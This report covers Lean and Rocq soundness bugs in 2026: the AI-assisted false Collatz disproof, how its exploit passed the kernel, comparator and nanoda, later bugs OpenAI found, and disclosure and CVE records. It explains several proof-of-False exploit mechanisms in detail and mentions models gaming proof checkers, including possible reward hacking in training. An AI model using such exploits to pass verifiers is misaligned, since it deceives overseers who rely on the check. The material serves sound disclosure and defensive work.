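On Saturday 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a repository containing a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and it contained no `sorry` placeholders. On Tuesday 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and opened a public issue, number 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner, who works at the non-profit that develops Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before it was merged. The patched release, Lean 4.32.2, is also dated 28 July. Leonardo de Moura,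 Lean's creator, later gave the history in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The hour is impressive, but it started when the developers received a short example. Before that, Gopinathan had to work out which of the many declarations in the supposed disproof was illegitimate. It is unclear how long that took him or when he first saw the repository.

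The story spread on Lean's public chat and on social media. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson announced the refutation as sensational news before explaining that it was wrong. He wrote that he was not gloating, because people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and for all he knew someone would discover "a new and monstrous bug" the next day.

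### What Kumar knew when he published

If Kumar knew on 25 July that the disproof was false, he released a working exploit without first reporting the bug. If he believed it, he published a mistaken result and other people discovered what was wrong. He has apparently made no public statement that settles the matter, but the other evidence suggests that he knew.

The most direct account is second-hand and comes from *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, in which two formal methods practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas discuss whether an AI could fool Lean's experts. Max says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company. According to Max, the company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped to write and whose own code has been proved correct. Such a checker looks more attractive when a popular rival has just accepted an invalid proof.

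In the Lean Language Reference's notes for 4.32.2, Lean's developers also credit Kumar with discovering the issue and Gopinathan with reporting it. They describe his proof as demonstrating that one file can exploit both checkers. Kumar had shown colleagues a proof of False in Isabelle in 2015 and had helped prove that HOL Light's kernel is sound, so he is very unlikely to have taken a machine-generated disproof of Collatz at face value.

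Kumar may not have followed every step of the AI's work, though. De Moura reports that Kumar could not rule out that the model had come across a public report of the nanoda bug. Someone who had built the exploit by hand would know where each part came from. Most likely, Kumar knew the proof was false when he published it but did not know exactly how the model had arrived at all of it.

### How an unused argument escaped checking

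Lean users define new kinds of data as inductive types, by listing the ways to build a value. Sometimes a type appears inside another type in its own definition, as in this example:

```lean
inductive Slot (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | empty : Slot α n
  | full  : α → Slot α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Slot Tree 7 → Tree
```

A `Slot` has two parameters, a type `α` and a number `n`. A full slot contains a value of type `α`, but no slot contains anything that depends on `n`. Programmers call such an unused parameter a phantom. A `Tree` is nested because one way to build it requires a slot that may contain another tree.

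The kernel handles nesting by temporarily rewriting the definition:

1. It makes a special copy of `Slot` for trees, which one could call `TreeSlot`. The copy is either empty or contains a tree.
2. It replaces `Slot Tree 7` with `TreeSlot` in the definition of `Tree` and checks the two types together.
3. It puts `Slot Tree 7` back and stores the definition.

The version that the kernel checks in step 2 omits the 7, because nothing in `TreeSlot` depends on it. This is harmless here, since 7 is a number. But an attacker could replace the 7 with an expression of the wrong type. The kernel would check the temporary version, accept it, and then store the original with the bad expression in it.

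Lean's front end prevents this in ordinary code, because it checks the arguments when the user writes the definition. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura called the fault an implementation bug and said Lean's underlying theory was unaffected. The fix makes the kernel check the arguments even if they disappear from the temporary version.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the exploit as a permanent test, describes the bad expression as a projection. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the horizontal coordinate of a point. The exploit applies a projection for a structure called C to a value of an unrelated structure called W, which is like asking for the horizontal coordinate of a date. If a proof can use a value of one type as though it had another, it may be possible to use harmless data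 as a proof of False.

A hash collision disguised the bad projection. A hash is a short number that a program computes from an expression to compare large expressions quickly, and a collision occurs when two different expressions have the same hash. Two particular expressions seldom collide by chance, so Kumar or the model probably searched for this pair. This also suggests that the file was a deliberate exploit rather than a failed attempt at mathematics.

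### Why comparator accepted it

Comparator had blocked Hanson's attack in January because exporting the proof as text changed his malformed number into an ordinary one. Hulin's bug also depended on something the export did not preserve. But Kumar's bad projection was a normal-looking expression that the export could reproduce exactly. When comparator gave the exported file to a fresh kernel, that kernel rewrote the nested type in the same way and skipped the same argument.

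Comparator isolates the untrusted program from the kernel, but that could not help here because the kernel still has to read the proof, and the proof itself exploited the mistake. The remaining protection was to run a second kernel with different code. Comparator can do this with nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker, which is fast enough that users have little reason not to run it. It rechecks all of Mathlib in 16 minutes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

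Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, because it checked the argument that Lean ignored, but it had a different bug until shortly before Kumar published. A projection records the name of the structure it is meant for, the number of the field and the value to take the field from. Older versions of nanoda did not check the name, so they could accept a projection for C applied to a value of W.

Lean would have rejected this expression if it had checked it, but the old version of nanoda checked it and accepted it. An attacker who knew only about Lean's bug could have used many kinds of bad argument, most of which nanoda would probably have caught, but the proof used one that nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was available around 21 July, about a week before Gopinathan opened his issue.

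The result of checking Kumar's file therefore depended on which versions a user had installed:

| Lean kernel | nanoda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.32.2 | Before the fix | Both accept the disproof |
| Before 4.32.2 | After the fix | Lean accepts it, nanoda rejects it |
| 4.32.2 | Before the fix | Lean rejects it, nanoda accepts it |
| 4.32.2 | After the fix | Both reject it |

Comparator users who had nanoda switched on were vulnerable only if two programs were outdated. Anyone who had updated nanoda in the few days before 25 July would have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it, even if nobody had known about the Lean bug. Users who ran comparator without nanoda had no protection until 28 July.

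A third checker would not necessarily have helped. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs. According to de Moura, it shared this one, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official version. Running lean4lean alongside the official kernel would therefore have tested the nested types twice with essentially the same method.

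### How easily people could spot the cheat

Max claims that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell that it was fake. He still expects a better fake to succeed. He has bet Thomas $256 that within a year someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose, even though two or more experienced Lean programmers have examined and discussed it.

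Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, bets that it won't. He expects AI systems to find more soundness bugs, but he thinks people who suspect a proof have many ways to examine it. With the Collatz exploit, for example, if someone prints the malformed type as ordinary Lean source and tries to compile it, the front end reports an error before the kernel is involved. Trying to inspect the declaration in Lean's interactive display also produces an error. A program could repeat the first test on every declaration in a large project. Investigators can also work from comparator's exported file without running the attacker's metaprogram.

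These tests would probably expose another exploit of the same kind, but only if someone is suspicious enough to run them. A disproof of Collatz invites suspicion because mathematicians have looked for a counterexample for decades. A false proof of something most mathematicians already believe would attract less suspicion. Experts can audit a small file well, but Thomas concedes that the same exploit would be much harder to find in a very large one, and he notes that language models can easily write 100 million lines.

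### Did a public report supply half of the exploit?

The nanoda bug had been public for only a few days when Kumar published a proof that used it. De Moura's postmortem includes two explanations for the timing. Kumar believes it was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had found Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find this bug, so two discoveries close together would not be surprising.

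Breitner's idea is compatible with coincidence, since it explains why such coincidences may now be common. The alternative that matters for disclosure policy is that the model used the report. If it did, a bug that Chen had disclosed responsibly and nanoda's developer had already fixed became part of an attack on people who hadn't updated.

The model is very unlikely to have learned about the report in training, because a few days is too short to collect the data, train a model and release it. It would have had to find the report while working, for example by searching the web or reading nanoda's public repository. The fix alone might have been enough, because a careful reader could infer from an added check on the name in a projection that the old version didn't check it.

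Independent discovery is also plausible. Stérin's agents had found two proofs of False in nanoda in March, using a model that was several months old by July. A model could also find such a flaw without analyzing nanoda's source code. If it already had the information that Lean ignored one argument, it could try different bad expressions there until nanoda accepted one. Nanoda takes about two milliseconds to check the Arena's version of the exploit, so testing each attempt would take almost no time.

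The false proof passed an older version of nanoda, which slightly favours independent discovery of the bug. Someone who learned of the bug from its report would probably also have learned that the current version was immune, and a demonstration against the current version would be more impressive. Someone who had installed nanoda earlier in July and then worked on the exploit for a week or two would end up with a proof that passed the older version. This is weak evidence, because a model told to get past whatever copy was on the machine could just as well have used a published flaw.

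Better evidence may exist in Kumar's records, and researchers could produce some of it themselves:

| Evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Kumar's logs contain the projection trick before Chen's report appeared | The report played no part |
| The logs show the model opening the report or the fix | The public report probably contributed |
| The same model, without internet access, repeatedly finds the flaw in the old nanoda | The report was unnecessary |
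| Earlier models fail at the same task | Stronger models help explain the timing |

The logs would be the most informative if they include every web page and file that the model opened. The experiments could show only what the model was able to do, so even if it succeeded offline, it might still have taken the easier route in July. Researchers would also need to make sure the model they test had not learned about the Collatz exploit in training, which becomes harder with every new release.

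It would also help to know how Chen found the nanoda bug. If he used a model similar to Kumar's, Breitner's explanation becomes much more likely, because similar models would tend to find the same weak points in the same code. If he found it by reading the code, the arrival of stronger models would explain only Kumar's discovery.

Even if the model did use Chen's report, that does not explain how it found the bug in Lean itself, which nobody had published. Hulin's issue was public by then, but it concerned opaque declarations and contained nothing specific about nested types. At most, the attacker learned from public reporting how to get past the second checker, after already finding a way past the first.

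### Three days without a bug report

The exploit was public for three days before anyone filed an issue. Those days should not count against open reporting, because Kumar published a false theorem rather than a bug report. If he had followed the practice common in Rocq, he would have opened an issue on 25 July with the proof attached. Lean's developers might then have released a fix that weekend, or on Monday if nobody was available. Users would still have been exposed, but probably for less time.

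A private report would have worked even better here. The developers could have prepared the release in secret and published it with the exploit after an embargo of only a day or two. Users would have lost little by not knowing, since the only useful workaround was to run an up-to-date nanoda, which the official guide already recommended for high-stakes proofs. In the earlier Isabelle and Rocq cases, the developers took months to agree on a repair or needed advice from users, so this case supports a short embargo more than those do.

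But an embargo works only if the finder wants one. If Max is right about the company launch, Kumar had a commercial reason to surprise people, and a private reporting address might not have changed his mind. The same is true of anyone who hopes to use a bug to collect a bounty. Lean's developers can offer such people credit or promise quick publication, but cannot stop them from posting a repository.

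The patch did not end the exposure either. In the Arena's results, 15 of 19 entries reject the exploit, including current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The official kernel from Lean 4.28.0 still accepts it, so a laboratory or proof marketplace still using an old version is vulnerable to an exploit that anyone can download. Private reporting would have left the same problem unless the developers had also withheld the example for several weeks, and even then the public fix would have revealed much of the example.

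The published accounts contain no report of a stolen bounty or a dishonest claim that used the bug. This is only weak evidence that nobody exploited it during those three days, because someone who had would have had no reason to mention it. The episode is also little evidence of how quickly an AI prover can turn a published bug into a false theorem. Kumar's false theorem came before the report of the Lean bug. It came about four days after the nanoda fix, but that gap is informative only if the model used the fix or the report behind it.

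The public repair did attract useful criticism. Arthur Adjedj commented that the proposed fix did not cover a related case. In his example, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, the definition uses a fixed value where it should repeat the type's own parameter. Lean already forbids this outside nested types, but checking the nested argument's type does not catch it because the type is correct.

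Nobody has turned Adjedj's example into a proof of False. The type it is nested in stores nothing that depends on the changed parameter, and if it did, the kernel would reject the definition for another reason. The Arena's maintainers therefore leave open whether a checker should accept the example. In their results, Lean's released kernel and nanoda accept it, while the kernel's nightly build rejects it.

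## CVE numbers assigned to Lean and Rocq inconsistencies after publication

When Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, it had no CVE number, so the tools that companies use to track vulnerable software could not warn anyone about it. A security researcher from outside the project asked for a number five days later. By the end of August, two Lean bugs and five Rocq bugs had received CVE numbers, all after the bugs were already public.

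### The advisory of 2 August 2026

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) described the bug on oss-security, a public mailing list. Brossard packaged the exploit so that anyone could run it with two commands. It proved "0 = 1" in Lean 4.31.0 with kernel checking at its strictest, and Lean reported that the proof used no axioms.

Most readers of that list have probably never used a proof assistant, so Brossard explained the danger in terms they knew. A malicious metaprogram could reach its victim inside a library, like other attacks on the software supply chain. He also mentioned Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, whose highest level requires a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification. If a faulty kernel had accepted such a proof, someone would have to recheck it.

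Brossard named no certified product that relied on Lean, but evaluators do deal with proof assistants. *Requirements on the Use of Coq* (2021), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria, covers such evaluations and includes sections on accounting for the version of Coq and on coqchk.

The advisory also noted that Lean had no SECURITY.md, the file where GitHub projects usually explain how to report a vulnerability. Lean's developers had not turned on GitHub's form for private reports either.

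### Lean's missing private channel

Lean's developers had discussed that form in April 2023, after an outsider raised it in a public issue (Böving, Ullrich and colleagues, 2023, *Vulnerabilities*). Sebastian Ullrich pointed out that the outsider's tool had automatically opened identical issues in 800 other projects. He doubted that it had found anything worse than what Lean allows by design, since any metaprogram can run arbitrary code. Kevin Buzzard, who teaches with Lean, said he had marked his students' projects inside a virtual machine for this reason. Eric Wieser wanted to enable the form anyway, "even if we just ignore what's posted". Nobody announced a decision, and Brossard found the form still switched off more than three years later.

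The discussion was about attacks on a user's computer, and for those Ullrich had a point. If opening a file can already delete everything on the disk, another way to do so is not very significant. The argument is weaker for soundness bugs, because comparator's users expect a reliable answer about hostile code, and some kernel bugs can make that answer wrong.

In April 2026, an ordinary security bug showed how the lack of a reporting channel could matter. Kiran Gopinathan, who would isolate the Collatz bug in July, had Anthropic's Claude attack lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up if it learned the code was proved correct. According to his post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), 16 testing programs ran the library almost 106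 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit unsigned integer can't exceed 2^64 − 1, so if n has that value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but may read far more data into them, overwriting the memory that follows. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault.

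Gopinathan published the faulty function and a five-line program that triggered the bug while the fix was still awaiting approval. Most of the software industry would typically embargo a bug like this, because a malicious file can trigger the overflow, the fix is simple, and users of a program written in Lean may not know that it contains Lean's runtime. But Lean apparently had no form for reporting bugs privately. None of the seven CVE numbers from August is for this bug.

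A flaw in Lean's editor software had followed the usual order a month earlier. A component for typing mathematical symbols put the user's text back into the page as unfiltered HTML, so a script hidden in the text could run. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32732* (2026), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE to 16 March and gives version 0.2.0 as the fix. It also lists a severity of 0.0, which is strange for a flaw that can run an attacker's script, because the scoring formula produces 0.0 only if every kind of damage is rated "none".

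Lean may have set up a private reporting channel since Brossard's advisory, but its developers' published response to the Collatz bug does not mention one. The Lean Language Reference promises more hardening, testing and independent checkers. Neither Rocq nor Isabelle appears to have published a security policy, so anyone who wants to report an inconsistency in either privately still has to contact a developer personally.

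### Seven numbers in August

VulnCheck, which can issue CVE numbers as well as catalogue them, acted on Brossard's request. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved the number for the Collatz bug on 10 August and published the entry on 20 August, 26 days after Kumar's repository appeared. VulnCheck published six more entries on 24 August.

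| CVE number | Bug | Fix named in the record |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72844 | Lean issue 14576, behind the false Collatz disproof | Lean 4.32.2 |
| CVE-2026-72711 | Lean issue 14484, found by Patrick Hulin | Lean 4.32.2 |
| CVE-2026-72703 | Rocq issue 21682, an argument that grows between functions | Rocq 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72705 | Rocq issue 21683, a statement equal to its own negation | Rocq 9.2.0 |
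| CVE-2026-72704 | Rocq issue 22024, a conversion between equal types | Proposed but not merged |
| CVE-2026-72714 | Rocq issue 22287, a safety check that stays off | None |
| CVE-2020-37268 | `Print Assumptions` misses a disabled safety check | None |

VulnCheck reserved the last number on 19 August 2026, according to OpenCVE's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* (2026), but the number starts with 2020, presumably the year the bug became public.

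Brossard was involved with all seven bugs. VulnCheck generally credits him alongside the original finder, and he published working exploits for at least six. For the four bugs with a released fix, the exploits added little risk beyond what the public issues had already created. The two unfixed guard checker and universe bugs are more of a problem, because anyone who searches for their CVE numbers finds an exploit but no fix.

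The universe bug is the clearest example. Rocq lets a module, a self-contained part of a file, temporarily switch off the check on universe levels:

```coq
Module M.
  Local Unset Universe Checking.
End M.
Test Universe Checking.   (* reports that the check is on *)
```

Rocq should turn universe checking back on when the module ends. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026) explains that Rocq restores the main setting but not a copy that the kernel uses. The user therefore sees that the check is on, while the kernel still accepts types that break the universe rules. Such types allow a proof of False through Hurkens' paradox, and `Print Assumptions` shows nothing wrong.

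The alert gives users a practical reason to avoid libraries that disable the check. The bug was already on Rocq's public tracker, so VulnCheck had nothing to keep secret. Under an embargo, a project would normally have published this warning with a fix, or at the deadline if no fix was ready.

The seven numbers are also a poor guide to which proof assistant has more bugs, because they mostly reflect which bugs Brossard and VulnCheck chose to process. The Lean Language Reference lists five soundness fixes in version 4.33.0, and only two of them correspond to numbers in this batch. Two of the Rocq numbers cover bugs from Stérin's search, which found seven proofs of False. No number in the batch covers Isabelle, a HOL system or nanoda, even though Kumar's exploit needed an outdated nanoda to get past both checkers.

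### How severe is a false proof?

Brossard scored the Collatz bug at 7.1 out of 10, and VulnCheck scored it at 6.8. They used different versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but most of their ratings agree.

| What the system asks | Brossard, version 3.1 | VulnCheck, version 4.0 | Reason in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack take place? | Local | Local | The victim builds or checks the project on their own machine |
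| How difficult is it? | Low | Low, with no special conditions | The exploit works every time |
| What access does the attacker need? | None | None | Anyone can publish Lean code |
| Must the victim do something? | Required | Passive | The victim has to build the project or import it |
| Damage to confidentiality | None | None | The bug reveals no secrets |
| Damage to integrity | High | High | The attacker can prove any statement |
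| Damage to availability | None | None | Lean keeps running |
| Does it harm other systems? | Yes | No | It depends on whether users of the proof count |

Integrity usually means that attackers cannot tamper with data, such as the balance of a bank account. The Collatz exploit makes the checker's answer untrustworthy without altering any stored file. Since people run a checker only for that answer, a high integrity rating seems right.

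Brossard and VulnCheck disagree about whether to count harm to other systems. Brossard counted harm to everything that relies on Lean's proofs, such as a verified program whose safety property turns out to be false. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* counts only harm to Lean. But VulnCheck also published a version 3.1 score with Brossard's original ratings, which include harm to other systems.

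Brossard's 7.1 is also a miscalculation. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-72844*, a Croatian copy of the record, gives 6.3 for the same version 3.1 ratings, and the published formula confirms this. Leaving out one negligible term, the calculation is:

```
impact          = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029)                   ≈ 3.99
exploitability  = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62        ≈ 1.83
score           = 1.08 × (3.99 + 1.83) ≈ 6.29, rounded up to 6.3
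```

The 0.56 stands for high damage to integrity. In the second line, the four factors after 8.22 stand for a local attack, low difficulty, no special access and a victim who has to act. The 1.08 applies because the bug harms other systems. If the victim did not have to act, 0.85 would replace 0.62 and the result would be 7.1, so Brossard may have changed the rating for victim action after calculating the score. The difference also affects the label, because 6.3 is medium and high starts at 7.0.

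The usual score is based on a local attack, which is a reasonable assumption for someone who downloads a Lean project. On a website that checks uploaded proofs and pays automatically, the exploit would arrive over the network and nobody would have to open anything. With those two changes, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.6. The usual score therefore understates the danger for the services with the most reason to expect fake proofs.

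VulnCheck gave all seven bugs the same version 4.0 ratings, so each scored 6.8. They include the bug behind the Collatz disproof, which can get past comparator, and Hulin's bug, which cannot. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) notes that Brossard's exploit for Rocq issue 22024 needs two additional axioms. The checker coqchk catches the `Print Assumptions` exploit. The scoring system has no rating for whether a recommended checker would stop the attack, which is what a user most needs to know.

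The National Vulnerability Database has not settled the question either. NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail* repeats VulnCheck's score and has none of its own.

### Mistakes in the advisory and the records

Brossard told readers on 2 August that no stable version of Lean contained the fix and advised them to install a nightly build, an automatic daily version meant for testing. But the Lean Language Reference dates the stable version with the fix, 4.32.2, to 28 July. He also called 4.31.0 the latest stable release at the time of the exploit, although 4.32.1 had come out three days before Kumar published. VulnCheck's entry corrected the first mistake by listing 4.32.2 as the fixed version. It also listed the first release candidate of 4.33.0 as vulnerable, which users might not expect from the higher number.

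More seriously, the official record could easily lead comparator users to conclude wrongly that they are safe. According to the record, an attacker must run a metaprogram in the same process as Lean, and comparator replays the proof in a separate process. But the export preserves the malformed definition, so the bug "can be exploited even when using comparator", according to Lean's own notes.

Brossard mentioned that the exploit had passed nanoda and concluded that an independent check was not enough. He left out that nanoda's developer had already fixed the separate bug that the exploit needed. Lean's notes mention this fix and urge users to update nanoda too. Someone who followed only the advisory might have updated Lean and kept an old nanoda.

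The entry for Hulin's bug gives the wrong version for the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail* lists 4.32.2, but the Lean Language Reference lists the fix under 4.32.1, released six days earlier. The error does little harm in practice, because users of 4.32.1 needed the next version anyway to fix the Collatz bug, but it would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether proofs checked with 4.32.1 were exposed to Hulin's bug.

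Errors like this spread because other databases copy the entries automatically. OSV's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* (2026), which software scanners can read, wrongly marks 4.32.1 as vulnerable to Hulin's bug. Its list of individual versions also includes releases of Lean 3, an older program. The list omits most releases of Lean 4, among them 4.31.0 and the older 4.9.0, on which the small DeepSeek model kept earning false successes. The entry also gives a range of vulnerable versions, whose upper limit is correct except that it includes 4.32.1. A scanner that uses this range should recognise the old versions, but one that uses only the list would miss them.

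### What the numbers set in motion

VulnCheck released the August 24 entries within a few seconds of one another, shortly after 20:08 UTC. Red Hat's security tracker had imported one of the Rocq bugs by 20:21 (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, 2026). Half an hour later, Vasilev opened a separate entry for Fedora (*CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, 2026), which assigned the bug to the maintainer of its Rocq package, so Fedora could learn of the bug without following Rocq's issue tracker.

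The fix reached users much more slowly. Fedora 45 received Rocq 9.3.0 on 6 October and Fedora 44 received it the next day. This was six weeks after the alert and about six months after Rocq 9.2.0 fixed the bug. The Fedora 45 update contained more than 200 packages, so it looks more like a routine rebuild than a response to the alert.

Fedora's system also closed the entry for the universe bug, three seconds after the first one, and named Rocq 9.3.0 as the fix (Vasilev, 2026, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*). In late November, the CVE record still listed no fixed version. Perhaps 9.3.0 fixed the bug and nobody updated the record, or perhaps the system closed the entry along with the others without anyone testing the exploit. A user who wants to be sure would have to run the exploit on 9.3.0.

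The entries also reached the oss-security mailing list, two months after they appeared in the CVE catalogue in August. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) links Hulin's bug to the third message in the list's archive for 26 October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) links to the fourth, and its entries for three other Rocq bugs link to the next three. According to HOL, an AI company unrelated to the HOL provers, the record for the `Print Assumptions` bug changed on the same day and also links to the list's archive. One person probably sent the whole series. Every bug in it was already in the catalogue, so the messages could alert more people but could not give advance warning.

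A CVE number is still useful without an embargo. An evaluator can look up the faults in the version of Lean used for a certificate, and a distributor can link its update to Lean's issue and VulnCheck's advisory even if each describes the bug differently. Companies that maintain hundreds of programs can also find out about a proof assistant that somebody installed years ago. For this purpose, an accurate list of affected versions matters more than the severity score.

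The catalogue is less helpful for showing whether anyone has used a bug. In November, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gave a 0.1 per cent chance that attackers would exploit Hulin's bug within 30 days. OffSeq, which displays that figure, advised users to upgrade "when convenient", and its sensors had recorded no attack traffic. But those sensors would be unlikely to detect a dishonest proof submitted to a bounty site, and an AI prover could exploit the bug during training without sending anything over the internet.

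## Lean bugs found with AI by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, August and September 2026

Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, fixed the two July bugs and several other faults in the kernel. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed three more kernel bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three with the help of the company's internal models.

### What the two releases repaired

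The Lean Language Reference marks which of the soundness bugs fixed in 4.33.0 affected comparator users. The notes for 4.33.1, from Lean (2026), mention only nanoda and other independent checkers. But two of the bugs fixed in 4.33.1 must also have affected comparator, because the official kernel of 4.33.0 accepted exported files that exploit them, and comparator gives the kernel the same kind of file. The table leaves out the two July bugs.

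| Release | Change | Fault | Did it affect comparator? | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.33.0 | 14607 | Missing checks on free variables (a possible soundness bug) | No | Not recorded |
| 4.33.0 | 14609 | A fault in the module system | No | Not recorded |
| 4.33.0 | 14613 | The kernel overlooked some universe levels that can turn out to be the level of propositions | Yes | Yes, according to a general remark in the notes |
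| 4.33.0 | 14616 | A user's names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | No | Not recorded |
| 4.33.1 | 14806 | A cache made the equality test depend on earlier comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| 4.33.1 | 14807, 14843 | The kernel failed to recognise some propositions | Yes | No |
| 4.33.1 | 14838 | An overflowing counter corrupted memory | Probably | Yes, because it does not use Lean's runtime |
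| 4.33.1 | 14833 | Old versions of a number library could miscalculate | Probably | Only if it does not use that library |

The counter bug was in Lean's runtime. For each object in memory, the runtime counts how many places refer to it, and frees the memory when none are left. The count has 32 bits, so someone who creates billions of references can make it wrap around, and the runtime may then free an object that is still in use. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could use this to prove False. (Two billion references of eight bytes each take up about 17 gigabytes, which probably explains the figure.) The runtime now freezes any object whose count overflows.

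The number library is GMP, which Lean uses for large integers. Lean's portable Linux releases had included version 6.1.2, and Lean now requires 6.3.0. By default, the kernel also does not compute any number that takes more than 128 megabytes to store.

Lean 4.33.1 also rejects the related case that Arthur Adjedj raised during the Collatz repair.

### The equality cache

The kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The test is meant never to pass expressions that differ, but it sometimes misses an equality. For example, it may find A equal to B and B equal to C, yet fail when it compares A with C directly.

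To save time, the kernel recorded successful comparisons and grouped equal expressions. Once it had checked that A equals B and B equals C, all three were in one group, so it accepted that A equals C. This was mathematically correct, since equality in Lean's logic is transitive. But the kernel could now reject a comparison at one time and accept the same comparison at another, depending on what it had compared before.

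Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that exploits this. It attacks recursors, the induction principles that the kernel generates for each new inductive type. For natural numbers, the user supplies a proof for 0 and a step that turns a proof for n, called the induction hypothesis, into a proof for n + 1. The kernel works out which arguments the step expects in one pass and writes the rule that supplies them in another. The attack makes the two passes disagree:

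1. The attacker defines a type with a constructor, one of whose arguments has a disguised type. The kernel can see through the disguise only if it considers A and C equal.
2. In the pass for the step, the kernel answers yes. It sees that the argument belongs to the type being defined, so the step gets an induction hypothesis and expects four arguments.
3. In the pass for the rule, the kernel answers no, so the rule supplies only three arguments.
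4. The next value therefore lands in the place of the missing induction hypothesis. The attacker uses this mix-up to build a proposition that computes to Bool, the type containing true and false.

Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. If true and false are both proofs of the same proposition, they are equal, which is a contradiction.

Like the Collatz exploit, this one needs a deliberate hash collision. The kernel consulted its record only if two expressions had the same hash. It numbered its temporary variables, so their names differed between the two passes. The exploit uses constants chosen so that the hashes match in one pass and differ in the other.

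The repaired kernel caches only the exact pairs it has compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the answer. Equality comparison is still not transitive. Lean Kernel Arena has three tests for this, and both the official kernel and nanoda accept the equations corresponding to A = B and B = C but reject A = C. Lean's developers also added a check on every recursor the kernel generates, which should catch such a mismatch even if something other than the cache causes it.

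### The test for propositions

Since all proofs of a proposition count as equal, the kernel must prevent anyone from reading data out of a proof. A small example shows why:

```lean
inductive Hidden : Prop where
  | mk : Bool → Hidden

example : Hidden.mk true = Hidden.mk false := rfl
```

`Hidden` is a proposition, and `Hidden.mk true` and `Hidden.mk false` are two proofs of it. Lean accepts the last line because it treats these proofs as equal. If a projection could extract the `Bool`, it would have to give equal results for equal proofs, so `true` would equal `false`.

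Before allowing a projection, the kernel therefore checks whether the value is a proof. It computes the universe that the value's type belongs to and compares it with Prop, the universe of propositions. An attacker could write a type for which this computation gets stuck. The old test then returned "not a proposition", and the kernel allowed the projection. If the kernel had also accepted the same type as a proposition elsewhere, the contradiction followed. The corrected test rejects the type if the computation does not end in a universe.

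Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* combines this bug with the cache bug. The cache makes a type look like a proposition in one context, and the faulty check fails to recognize it as one in another. A second test reaches the same forbidden projection without the cache, so fixing the cache alone would not have prevented it.

Nanoda accepted the false proof too. Ramana Kumar's exploit in July needed a different bug in each checker, but this one relied on the same kind of mistake in both. One of the bugs fixed in 4.33.0 also involved failing to recognise the level of propositions, so this part of a kernel seems easy to get wrong. By late November nanoda rejected the Arena's tests for the bug.

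### How OpenAI reported the bugs

No published source describes how Selsam's reports reached Lean's developers, whether anyone withheld details until a fix was ready, or how long OpenAI's agent took to build its exploits. The July bugs have public issue numbers, but for Selsam's bugs, the release notes list only the numbers of the fixes. This is weak evidence that he reported them privately, because release notes normally list only code changes.

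The order of events is clearer for the cache bug. According to Lean's developers, Selsam reported the bug, and an OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits from it. Nanoda caught both. Lean's developers also added a test for the proposition bug, based on an exploit that OpenAI's internal models generated and Selsam submitted.

The dates are weak evidence of how quickly the agent worked. The official kernel had the cache bug in version 4.33.0 on 10 August and no longer had it on 21 August, but Selsam may have reported the bug before 10 August. The agent could have taken minutes or days. It started from a known flaw, so its success shows that an AI system can use a kernel bug to prove a false theorem, but not how quickly one could do so from a public report.

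It is not entirely clear how OpenAI came to find the bugs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Max suggests that a model may have found some of them by cheating to earn rewards in training. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 attribute all three to "AI adversarial testing", which sounds like a deliberate search. If Max is right, a model may have been rewarded for proofs of false theorems before anyone reported the bug it exploited.

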